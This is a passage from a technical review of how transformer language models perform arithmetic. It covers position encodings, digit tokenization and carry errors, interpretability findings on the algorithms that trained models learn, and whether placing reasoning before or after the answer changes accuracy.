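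Unfamiliar distances can lower a model's accuracy even when the input is no longer than in training. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept every input at 256 tokens and trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. All the models did well at those delays, but at other delays, models with rotary encoding did worst and models with no position encoding did best. Rotary encoding had an advantage when a model learned two copying tasks with very different delays. Training on both tasks lowered accuracy at familiar delays in models with ALiBi or no position encoding, but not in models with rotary encoding.

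Two theoretical papers give reasons to doubt that rotary encoding handles long inputs well. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) says that rotary encoding in practice acts much like a lookup at a fixed distance and may impair length generalization. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) cites evidence that its apparent success on long texts can be superficial, because a model may keep predicting well without using distant tokens effectively. A lookup at a fixed distance suits a task that always needs the previous word, but not one that requires matching columns in numbers of any length.

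Removing the encoding is not a general solution. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared nine encodings in models of three sizes. They trained on inputs of up to size 32 and tested on inputs of up to 256. No encoding worked for every task:

- Sine-wave absolute encodings generalized when the model had to look up an item by its position number.
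- Relative encodings generalized when it had to find the symbol that followed the last occurrence of another.
- Only models without an encoding generalized when they had to track brackets nested to any depth, and only one of five runs did so, in a single configuration.

None of the nine encodings generalized on binary addition with the answer in plain order. This result is weak evidence about addition in general, because each model saw only 8,192 training examples, while McLeish and colleagues used 20 million. Altabaa and colleagues also didn't test Abacus embeddings or position coupling.

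### Which encoding to use

For a model trained from scratch on numbers of varying length, position coupling and Abacus embeddings have the strongest evidence. Index hints are an alternative when only the text can be changed, not the architecture. If nobody knows which tokens should match, a few options are worth comparing, including no position encoding. Each comparison needs several random seeds and a validation set of inputs longer than those in training.

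Someone using a pretrained model usually has to accept its encoding. Changing it during fine-tuning did not help Llama-3.1-8B in the *Number Cookbook* experiments. Zero-padding, index hints and written steps can still be used because they change only the text, but the results in the table above come from small models trained only on addition.

### Grouping digits from the left or the right

Column labels depend on each digit being a separate token, which is not true of every model. GPT-3's tokenizer had tokens for common strings, so one three-digit number might have its own token while the next did not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and they split longer numbers into groups of three from the left, whereas people count from the right when they add commas.

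Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, use the example 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| From the right | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With groups from the right, each answer token comes from one pair of tokens: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. This example has no carries between groups, but a carry would add 1 to the group on its left.

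With digits grouped from the left, the first pair gives 830 + 352 = 1182, which has too many digits for one token. The model writes 118 and keeps the 2 for the next token. The second pair gives 208 + 945 = 1153. Its leading 1 carries into the 2 to make 3, and the next two digits complete the token 315. Its final 3 goes into the last token, before the 6 from 0 + 6. The second and third tokens of the answer each combine parts of two pairs because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added.

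Singh and Strouse forced the models to group digits from the right by putting commas in the numbers. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well as commas. Separators that grouped digits from the left didn't help, and neither did extra spaces. The gain therefore came from the grouping, not from familiar punctuation or more tokens to compute with.

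### The errors that misalignment causes

With digits grouped from the left, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer was longer than both numbers. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. In the worked sum, the fourth digit is the 3 at the start of 315, the first digit that has to move to a different group. The wrong digits varied a lot, so a missed carry can't explain most of them.

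When the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors in 900 sums with digits grouped from the left. With digits grouped from the right, it made 25 errors in 1,300 sums of all kinds. Nearly all of these remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token. That digit receives any carry from the next token, which the model hasn't written yet, so these errors look like failures to anticipate the carry. Accuracy did not depend on the total number of carries.

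GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the examples in the prompt showed how to rewrite the problem with commas before solving it, accuracy was nearly as high as when the problem already had commas. Using commas only in the answer helped less, so grouping the input correctly also mattered.

### One digit or three per token

Even with aligned groups, token size affects what a model has to learn. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) point out that a model with three-digit tokens must choose the whole answer 578 from 1,000 possibilities. In training, an answer of 579 gets no credit for the correct 5 and 7. A model with one-digit tokens chooses each of the three digits from ten possibilities and gets a separate training signal for each choice.

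They trained four-layer models on three-digit sums in reversed order. Accuracy, averaged over the five best saved versions of each model, was 100% with one-digit tokens and 85.3% with three-digit tokens. They also mixed the two, and concluded from the training curves that the output tokens matter most, because models with three-digit output tokens learned less reliably whatever the input tokens were. The accuracies support this less clearly, since models with one-digit inputs and three-digit outputs reached 98.9%, and those with the opposite arrangement reached 98.6%. Using one-digit tokens on either side was enough to bring accuracy close to 100%.

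Large models with three-digit tokens can still do short arithmetic accurately, despite the results of these small experiments. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3, which has multi-digit tokens, scored 100% on short sums and subtractions, while Gemma 2, which has one-digit tokens, scored 98.5% on addition and 99.5% on subtraction.

### How current models split numbers

Developers still tokenize numbers differently. Qwen models use one token per digit, while OpenAI's recent open models and newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes. Sums can therefore still be misaligned.

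It is less clear how much accuracy newer models lose as a result. In Singh and Strouse's tests, later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same problem. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4's June 2023 version but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they assume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models overcome the misalignment better. The sums in *Modular Arithmetic* can't settle this because their numbers are too short to be misaligned much.

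Comparisons between models often ignore how each model splits numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only about 10% reported the models' schemes for splitting numbers, and 69% compared models with different schemes without saying so. Differences in arithmetic scores may therefore partly reflect differences in tokenization.

For a new model that has to do exact arithmetic, one-digit tokens are the safest choice because they can't be misaligned. But a long number can need up to three times as many of them as three-digit tokens, which raises the cost of training and use. If that matters, three-digit tokens grouped from the right avoid most of the extra length and keep the groups aligned.

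Developers can test whether commas help a deployed model by giving it the same long sums with and without them, including many whose answers have more digits than either number. If commas help, the program that prepares the prompt can insert them in the problem and any solved examples, then remove them from the answer.

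## Checking which algorithm the model learned

Testing a model on sums written with and without commas shows whether the format helps, but not how the model computes its answers. Two procedures can give the same answer to almost every random sum and still fail on different rare ones. Someone who knows which procedure the model uses can predict which sums it will get wrong.

### One layer and three heads

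Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, worked out the algorithm that a transformer with one layer and three attention heads uses to add. They trained the model from scratch on sums of two five-digit numbers in plain order, with one token per digit. Training covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so memorization can't explain the model's low average error.

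They started from what any correct method has to know about a column:

- the last digit of the column's sum, before any carry comes in
- whether the two digits sum to 10 or more
- whether they sum to exactly 9

Quirke and Barez then looked at where each head attends. Just before the model writes a digit, the heads attend to that digit's column and the two columns to its right. For the thousands digit, one head adds the two digits in the thousands column. Another works out whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither. The remaining head checks only whether the tens column produces a carry. These results can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP has memorized the correct digit for each combination, though they didn't test this.

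Ablation supported the rest of the account. Overwriting the activations at one token position at a time showed that only six of the 18 positions mattered, starting with the equals sign. Overwriting any one of these six mostly spoiled only the answer digit the model was about to write. One head evidently does the basic adding, because overwriting its output raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while overwriting either of the other two raised it only to 0.08.

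A circuit like this has a lookahead of two, which is enough for 45 + 55 = 100. On 445 + 555 = 1000 it should fail:

| Digit to write | Sum of its own column | Next column | Column after that | Circuit's digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The thousands digit depends on a carry that starts in the units column, and no head attends to that column at this step. As the circuit implies, the trained model had low loss on sums like 45 + 55 but high loss on sums like 445 + 555, even though Quirke and Barez had added extra cascading carries to the training data. They also trained another model with different starting weights, a different optimizer and a plus sign at the start of each answer. It used essentially the same circuit and had the same weakness.

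### What a second layer changed

The failure went away when *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) kept plain order and added a second layer, although Quirke and Barez had attributed the failure to the order of writing. The one-layer model had made 12,621 errors per million sums. Seven two-layer models, for numbers of five, six or ten digits, made at most two per million.

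Smaller changes didn't reduce the loss. In a one-layer model, more examples of cascading carries only sped up training. Adding heads didn't help, and neither did adding tokens between the problem and the answer to give the model more positions to compute in. This is probably because extra heads and tokens add parallel work, while a second layer adds a sequential step. Two layers with only two heads each weren't enough either.

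The accurate models put each column into one of three states: it produces a carry, it will pass one on, or it will do neither. If $s_i$ is the sum of the digits in column $i$, counting from the right, then column $i$ sends a carry to the left when

$$s_i \ge 10, \quad\text{or}\quad s_i = 9 \text{ and column } i-1 \text{ sends a carry.}$$

The models classify the columns while reading the second number, at positions the one-layer model never used. By the time they write the first digit, they have computed whether a carry reaches it.

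Quirke and colleagues rejected two other explanations before settling on this one. In one of them, the model stores the full sum of each column, from 0 to 18, and works out every answer digit before writing any. This would also give the right answers, but their experiments showed that the model works out only the carries early and adds each column just before writing its digit. When they copied the outputs of attention heads from one sum into another, the answers changed as their final explanation implied. They also think the MLP layers combine the column states, but the evidence for this is weaker.

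So plain order makes cascading carries the hardest sums, but depth helps to decide whether a model gets them wrong.

### A lookahead of one in larger models

Models with billions of parameters have far more than two layers, so depth shouldn't stop them from handling these carries. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B still make errors, and propose that these models look only one column ahead. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have long since surpassed them.

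Suppose a model is adding $k$ numbers, and the digits in the next column to the right sum to $t$. The carry into that column can be anything from 0 to $c_{\max} = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The proposed rule works out the carry that the column would send in the two extreme cases:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

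If they agree, the model uses that carry. If they differ, it picks one at random.

For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so the tens column carries 1 whether or not the units column does. The first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is correct. For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the tens column carries 1 only if the units column does. The rule therefore gives a first digit of 3 or 4 with equal probability, though the correct sum is 402.

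#### What the probes can show

Mistral and Gemma use one token per digit. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes on their activations just before each model wrote the hundreds digit. The probes recovered that digit well and the tens digit less well, but got the units digit right less than 24% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models do not use the units column at this point.

That conclusion is too strong, because the units column affects the hundreds digit only through its carry. If a probe could read only the carry, its best guess for the units digit would be 0 when there is a carry and 9 when there isn't, which is right for 19 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. A model could therefore represent the carry perfectly while a probe for the units digit scores about 19%.

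#### Five kinds of carry

The accuracy tests are more informative. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums. The sets differ in how carries affect the hundreds digit, and the table gives each model's accuracy on that digit.

| Type of sum | Example | Carry according to the rule | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
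| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 1 | 100% | 99% |
| Cascading carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 0 or 1 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 0 or 1 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the rule predicts, but less often than it predicts. A model that ignored the units column would average about 50% over the last two rows however it guessed, because the correct carry is 1 in one row and 0 in the other. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both must use the units column on many of these sums. If they guess on the rest, Mistral uses it on about half of these sums and Gemma on about two-thirds.

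The overall accuracy that Baeumel and colleagues predict from the rule also needs correcting. They treat the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, which gives

$$\frac{18 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{19} = 97.4\%.$$

The 97.4% prediction assumes that two random digits sum to 9 one time in 19. They actually do so one time in ten, so the prediction should be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. On ordinary sums, Gemma got the first digit right 97.1% of the time, or 98.0% with a solved example in the prompt. Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The close match with 97.4% is therefore partly a coincidence, and three of the four scores are higher than the rule predicts.

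With four numbers, the correction lowers the predicted accuracy from 88% to 85%. Nine of the 37 possible column sums leave the carry uncertain, and those nine occur 30% of the time. The models' accuracy fell as Baeumel and colleagues gave them more numbers to add. It roughly followed the uncorrected predictions but was lower than predicted with eight or more numbers.

#### Moving the errors to a token boundary

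Llama-3 writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and it got the hundreds digit right on at least 99% of the sums in every row of the table. To test whether it had the same limit between tokens, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where it has to write 223 first. In this sum, the tens produce a carry, which passes into the thousands because the hundreds digits sum to 9. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like this one, but not when the carry came directly from the hundreds.

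The larger tokens moved the errors to the boundary between tokens. GPT-3.5 also made most of its remaining mistakes there after commas aligned its digit groups.

### Carry errors in later models

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. It gave them 100 random addition problems for each number length from one to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made some errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code.

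Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One of them, misalignment, was the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In this mistake, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted by a few places. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, where grouping digits from the left or from the right gives the same tokens.

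The other, which accounted for most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, is what Bie and colleagues call a close carry error. The model writes a digit that is 1 too high when the column to its right totals 9, or 1 too low when that column totals 10, including any incoming carry. These errors look largely independent, so if each close carry goes wrong with probability $p$, a sum with $n$ close carries is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. A random 50-digit sum has about ten, so a 2% error rate on each would leave about 82% of answers correct.

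These results don't show that the newer models use a lookahead of one, because the close carries that Bie and colleagues count include two kinds of column that total 10. In some, the digits sum to 9 and a carry comes in, which a lookahead of one can't predict. In others, the digits themselves sum to 10, which it handles correctly. A reasoning model may also still use its hidden reasoning when asked for only the answer.

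Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that fits close carry errors more naturally. They studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, and propose that the model estimates the incoming carry as a continuous quantity. If $t_1$ is the digit sum of the next column, $t_2$ that of the column after it, and so on, this quantity is

$$\Phi = \frac{t_1}{10} + \frac{t_2}{100} + \frac{t_3}{1000} + \cdots,$$

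and the true carry is its whole-number part. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The model's estimate contains some noise, which can push it past a whole number when $\Phi$ is close to one. The digit is then off by one.

In Qwen3-4B's last layer, activations with the same column sum were arranged in order of $\Phi$. Activations for wrong answers tended to lie between the clusters for neighbouring digits. Most of this evidence is correlational, although Wen and colleagues also used the decoded quantities to correct some of the model's errors during generation.

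The two accounts give different predictions for 150 + 250. The tens digits sum to 10, so a lookahead of one always gives the right carry, but $\Phi$ is exactly 1.00, so even slight noise could cause an error. For 149 + 259, the tens digits sum to 9, so a lookahead of one leaves the carry to a guess, while $\Phi$ is 1.08, a little further from the boundary. Comparing many sums of each kind would help show which account better describes a given model.

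### Adding without a carry

Some models add short numbers without a separate carrying step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, while a parallel pathway uses the 6 and the 9 to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to distinguish 95 from other numbers ending in 5, such as 85 and 105.

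When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the usual method of carrying the 1. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of which algorithm it used.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes models that represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve that climbs as it circles. The point's height represents the number's size, and its angle represents repeating properties such as the last digit. The model adds numbers by combining their angles, like moving a clock hand. The multiplication model that learned from written steps also represented digits with repeating waves.

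According to Bie and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found that a single arithmetic problem activates several independent, flawed mechanisms in a model, each of which makes the correct answer more likely.

These descriptions may be compatible, since a model could use a helix both to estimate size and to track the last digit. But they all concern short sums. When an answer fits in one token, the model writes all the digits at once, so their order can't cause errors. Methods like these might explain how Llama-3 handles a cascading carry inside a token.

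### One format, two algorithms

Even in small models, the format doesn't always determine the algorithm. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to write 16 different whole numbers from smallest to largest, with one token per number. The models had the same architecture, saw the same data in the same order, and differed only in their starting weights. All of them learned to sort perfectly.

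Removing the second attention layer showed that models with similar accuracy worked differently. Some still sorted every list without it, while the others got almost none right. The models that needed both layers also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, but those that used only the first layer did not.

A single attention layer has trouble telling close numbers apart. In the models that relied on it, attention spread over about 3.6 numbers at a time, compared with 1.5 in the models that used both layers. These one-layer solutions failed on lists of consecutive numbers, even short ones. Random lists of 16 rarely contain many close numbers, but longer lists drawn from the same range contain more. In the two-layer solutions, the first layer seems to handle most small gaps and the second larger ones.

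Small changes to the starting weights affected which algorithms the models learned. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26% of models learned to use both algorithms. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100%, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero.

Using more layers can make a model worse at a task. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of model to find the smallest number in a list, and the solutions that used only one attention layer worked better on long lists than those that used both. The two-layer solutions did poorly when many numbers were close to the smallest, which happens more often as lists grow.

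Quirke and colleagues, by contrast, found the same algorithm in all seven of their accurate addition models. Spare capacity may explain the difference. Addition needed at least two layers, but one attention layer is enough to sort a list without repeats, so a two-layer sorting model can learn to use both layers or only one. Anyone who trains a model with layers to spare should therefore train it from several sets of starting weights and test each version on inputs that are rare at the training length but common at longer ones.

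### Reading a carry without controlling it

Finding the algorithm is much harder in a full-sized language model. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of its training. Dalton compared the model after supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and final reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

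Linear probes applied at the end of the prompt correctly identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the fine-tuned version and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common value would score 57%.

Dalton then tried to switch the carry, which should change one answer digit by 1 and leave the others alone. None of three methods did this reliably:

- Pushing the activations along the direction that the probe had found had no more effect than pushing them in random directions.
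- Learning which part of the activations to swap between two sums, and then swapping it, gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the fine-tuned version and 12.5% for the final one.
- Replacing the activations of eight tokens just before the column's calculation never gave the predicted answer in 64 pairs of sums.

Dalton notes that the model may spread its carries over more tokens and layers than these methods changed, or may not represent them as separate quantities. The failure doesn't rule out carries, but a probe alone would have suggested a much neater algorithm than anyone has demonstrated.

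#### Carries on the page

Dalton also compared answers with and without written reasoning, and tried a prompt that asked for the answer's digits in reverse order (for example, 2196 instead of 6912).

| Version of Olmo-3 | Answer only | With reasoning | Plain order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.1% | 84.1% | 81.6% | 22.7% |
| After preference training | 83.3% | 80.8% | 78.7% | 43.8% |
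| Final | 86.9% | 93.1% | 85.9% | 56.9% |

Only the final version's gain from reasoning was statistically significant, and it wasn't significantly larger than the fine-tuned version's. The comparison also leaves out problems on which a version failed to finish either response. This removed about half of the final version's six-digit sums, so the table is weak evidence of how well reasoning works on the hardest problems. However, all three versions were more accurate with reasoning written by the final version than with reasoning from the earlier stages.

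The written carries had a clearer effect than the internal ones. Dalton blocked the final version's attention to a pair of statements in the reasoning, one that worked out a carry and one that used it. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair lowered it to 78.6%. Blocking the carry statements also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the lost carry can't account for the whole drop.

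Sums in which a carry ran through every column were the easiest, with at least 96.8% accuracy in every version, which goes against the idea of a short lookahead. The hardest sums had digits that suggested carries but no long chain, and their accuracy was between 65.6% and 73.8%. But half of the responses included written reasoning, which removes the need to look ahead. Some of the long chains may also have been in the training data, since the only four-digit test sum Dalton found in the public post-training data was 9999 + 1.

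The reversed answers were much less accurate in all three versions. Dalton used different sums for the two orders, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but they are too large to be an accident of sampling. A model that has learned to write numbers in plain order probably has to find the answer as usual and then reverse it, which is an extra step. Putting a vertical bar between the digits of the problem also lowered accuracy, by 11 to 30 percentage points.

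## Placing the answer before or after the reasoning

In Dalton's tests on addition, the final version of Olmo-3 did better when it wrote its reasoning before the answer. If the answer has to come first, the model gets one pass through its layers for each answer token, and the reasoning it writes afterward can't change those tokens.

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then those in 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3. A model that reasons first can track the ball one swap at a time:

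| Swap | Where the ball was | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 and 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each line depends only on the line above and one swap. A model that answers first has to write "3" immediately, so it must combine all four swaps inside its layers. It could combine the first two swaps and the last two in parallel, then combine the results. That takes two rounds instead of four, and ten rounds would be enough for 1,024 swaps. But the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails when the list of swaps is long enough.

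Starting with "The ball is now in position" doesn't help much. It gives the model a few more passes, but the words are the same whatever the answer is, so they can't carry an intermediate result forward. If the model then wrongly writes "1", it may go on to trace the swaps correctly and contradict itself, but a program that reads only the first answer will still get the wrong result.

### What written steps add in theory

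Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC0, assuming its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. TC0 contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length and a gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.

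Tracking the ball through an arbitrarily long list of swaps is outside TC0 if TC0 is smaller than NC1, as complexity theorists generally believe. Combining swaps in pairs requires a circuit whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, which NC1 allows. Multiplying two numbers is inside TC0, so this theorem can't explain why small models struggle with long products. The lower bound from Amiri and colleagues applies to a more restricted kind of attention.

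Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, used the same assumption about TC0 and NC1 to study arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. They proved that a fixed-depth transformer can't answer these problems directly at every input length unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in that length. A transformer of constant size is enough if it writes out the derivation before answering.

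The number of written steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much they add in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), with a slight change to the standard architecture for the last two rows:

| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more |
| About $n$ | Any task that needs only a fixed number of states, such as tracking the ball |
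| Polynomial in $n$ | Everything a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues similarly showed that transformers storing every number with a fixed number of bits can reproduce any circuit of $T$ gates by writing $T$ steps.

These theorems all concern inputs of unlimited length, and they describe what some setting of the weights could do, not what training produces. They don't rule out a model answering a question with four swaps, or forty, in one pass. How much a real model can do without writing out intermediate steps has to be measured.

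In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tested models on math problems without letting them write out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a person 3.5 minutes, and the problem length at which models succeed half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. A model estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure. Answering first evidently reduces accuracy on short problems less than it used to, but problems with more steps still need written reasoning.

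### When the answer needs calculation

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the study that popularized chain-of-thought prompting, includes an early test of order. It placed the reasoning after the answer in the solved examples given to the model, to test whether written reasoning helps only by helping the model recall relevant knowledge. If so, reasoning should work just as well after the answer. On GSM8K, Google's LaMDA scored 14.3% with the reasoning first, 6.1% with the reasoning last and 6.5% with no reasoning.

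Models have improved a lot since then, but the order can still make a large difference. For *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 problems, each with three or four numbers hidden in about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model had to find the numbers and use them to compute a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5-7B got 91.8% of the problems right when told to give its reasoning first and 29.4% when told to give its answer first.

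The same researchers tested diffusion language models, which start with a block of blanks and can fill them in any order. LLaDA-8B normally fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. Its accuracy fell only from 69.0% to 57.3% when the answer had to appear at the top. It filled in the answer after about 10 of 256 steps for X + Y + Z, but after about 63 for (X + Y) × Z, when much of the text below was already in place.

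When Yu and colleagues made LLaDA fill in its blanks from left to right, the loss grew from 12 to 17 points. Qwen's loss was 62 points, so the order of filling can't account for most of the difference between the two models. Delaying the answer also wasn't enough on the hardest formula, (X − Y × Z) × W, where LLaDA left the answer until about step 203 and got only one of 109 problems right.

*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that a diffusion model can also make the opposite mistake, committing to its answer before it has settled the reasoning above it. The researchers gave three models a marked slot for the answer, which encouraged them to answer early. Delaying the answer then led to higher accuracy than delaying part of the reasoning. So when the model commits to the answer matters more than where the answer appears on the page, though an autoregressive model can't separate the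 two because it writes in order.

### When the answer depends on an image

Results are much more mixed for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) gave two models with about 7 billion parameters the same instructions and changed only whether a short explanation came before or after the answer. The table gives accuracy for the general-knowledge questions and F1 scores for the others, in which the model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

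| Type of question | Qwen2.5-VL, explanation first | Qwen2.5-VL, answer first | LLaVA-1.5, explanation first | LLaVA-1.5, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, easy | 86.2% | 87.8% | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge, hard | 80.0% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| Image supports the sentence | 81.3% | 81.7% | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| Neither | 55.1% | 54.1% | 14.2% | 11.4% |
| Image contradicts the sentence | 79.2% | 52.1% | 62.4% | 75.6% |

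Qwen's advantage from explaining first amounts to only three of the 70 hard questions. The difference on contradictions is much more reliable because it comes from 5,720 examples, but it goes in opposite directions for the two models.

Another test suggests that some order effects are shifts in bias. Qwen had to choose which of two images matched a caption. When it explained first, it scored 71.5% if the first image was correct and 55.5% if the second was. When it answered first, it scored 42.5% and 82.5%. The averages are almost the same, at 63.5% and 62.5%, so whether Qwen explained or answered first mainly changed which image it tended to pick. A test with the correct image always in the same position would have shown a large effect on accuracy.

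Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on examples in both orders. Answering first now gave both models slightly higher F1 scores for all three relations between image and sentence. Before fine-tuning, explaining first had also produced more responses that broke the required format.

#### Driving and robot control

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found a more consistent advantage for answering first. Their main model, built at the carmaker Li Auto, takes a camera image from a car park and outputs a command such as "turn right". Its F1 score was 72.14% when it reasoned before giving the command and 74.50% when it gave the command and then explained it. A version trained without reasoning scored 73.49%.

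These versions differed in their training as well as their output order. A model trained on an equal mix of both orders gives a cleaner comparison, because only the prompt changed. It scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it answered first. Two other models, again with only the prompt changed, also scored higher when they answered first on each of three sets of questions about videos, by 1.1 to 4.1 points. On 90 robot tasks, separately trained models succeeded 67.1% of the time when they reasoned first and 69.2% when they acted first.

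When the driving model had written reasoning, it relied heavily on it. Lin and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a fixed passage that always recommended a right turn, and the F1 score fell to 11.84%. When they kept the model's own description of the scene but changed the recommended direction, the score was 16.80%. Such a model will tend to repeat mistakes in its reasoning, even if the image shows the right answer.

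Shortening the explanations to only the details relevant to the decision removed most of the disadvantage, raising the reasoning-first score to 73.85%. Reasoning first helped a model with much less prior training on driving, which scored 68.89% with reasoning and 63.73% without it. Writing out the steps seems to help when the model can't yet get the answer directly from the image, and to hurt performance once it can.

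The answer-first model did about one point better than the model trained without reasoning. An explanation can't influence a command that comes before it, so the benefit must come from training on the explanations. Once trained, the model can stop after the command, which avoids generating almost all of the output, since its explanations averaged 130 tokens and its commands three.

### Order set by other questions and instructions

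A short answer can act as an intermediate step for the next one. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models general rules about invented things, then added facts one at a time. After each fact, the model first answered whether a conclusion still held, then whether the fact had strengthened it, weakened it or made no difference.

The researchers also asked these two questions in the opposite order. In cases where the model had believed the conclusion and the new fact defeated it, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled the fact as weakening 97.0% of the time in the usual order, but only 26.4% when the labelling question came first. For Qwen3-32B without extended thinking, the figures were 80.3% and 41.4%. Only one of the five models improved, and it had scored zero in the usual order because it used the wrong labels.

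Most of the models got worse at judging the conclusion when that question came second, so each answer did not simply help the next. Sadhu and colleagues think that judging the conclusion first prompts reasoning that helps with both questions. The models may also have often mislabelled the fact and then given a second answer consistent with that mistake. The experiment swaps two questions rather than an answer and its explanation, so it is only indirect evidence about how the order of answers and explanations matters.

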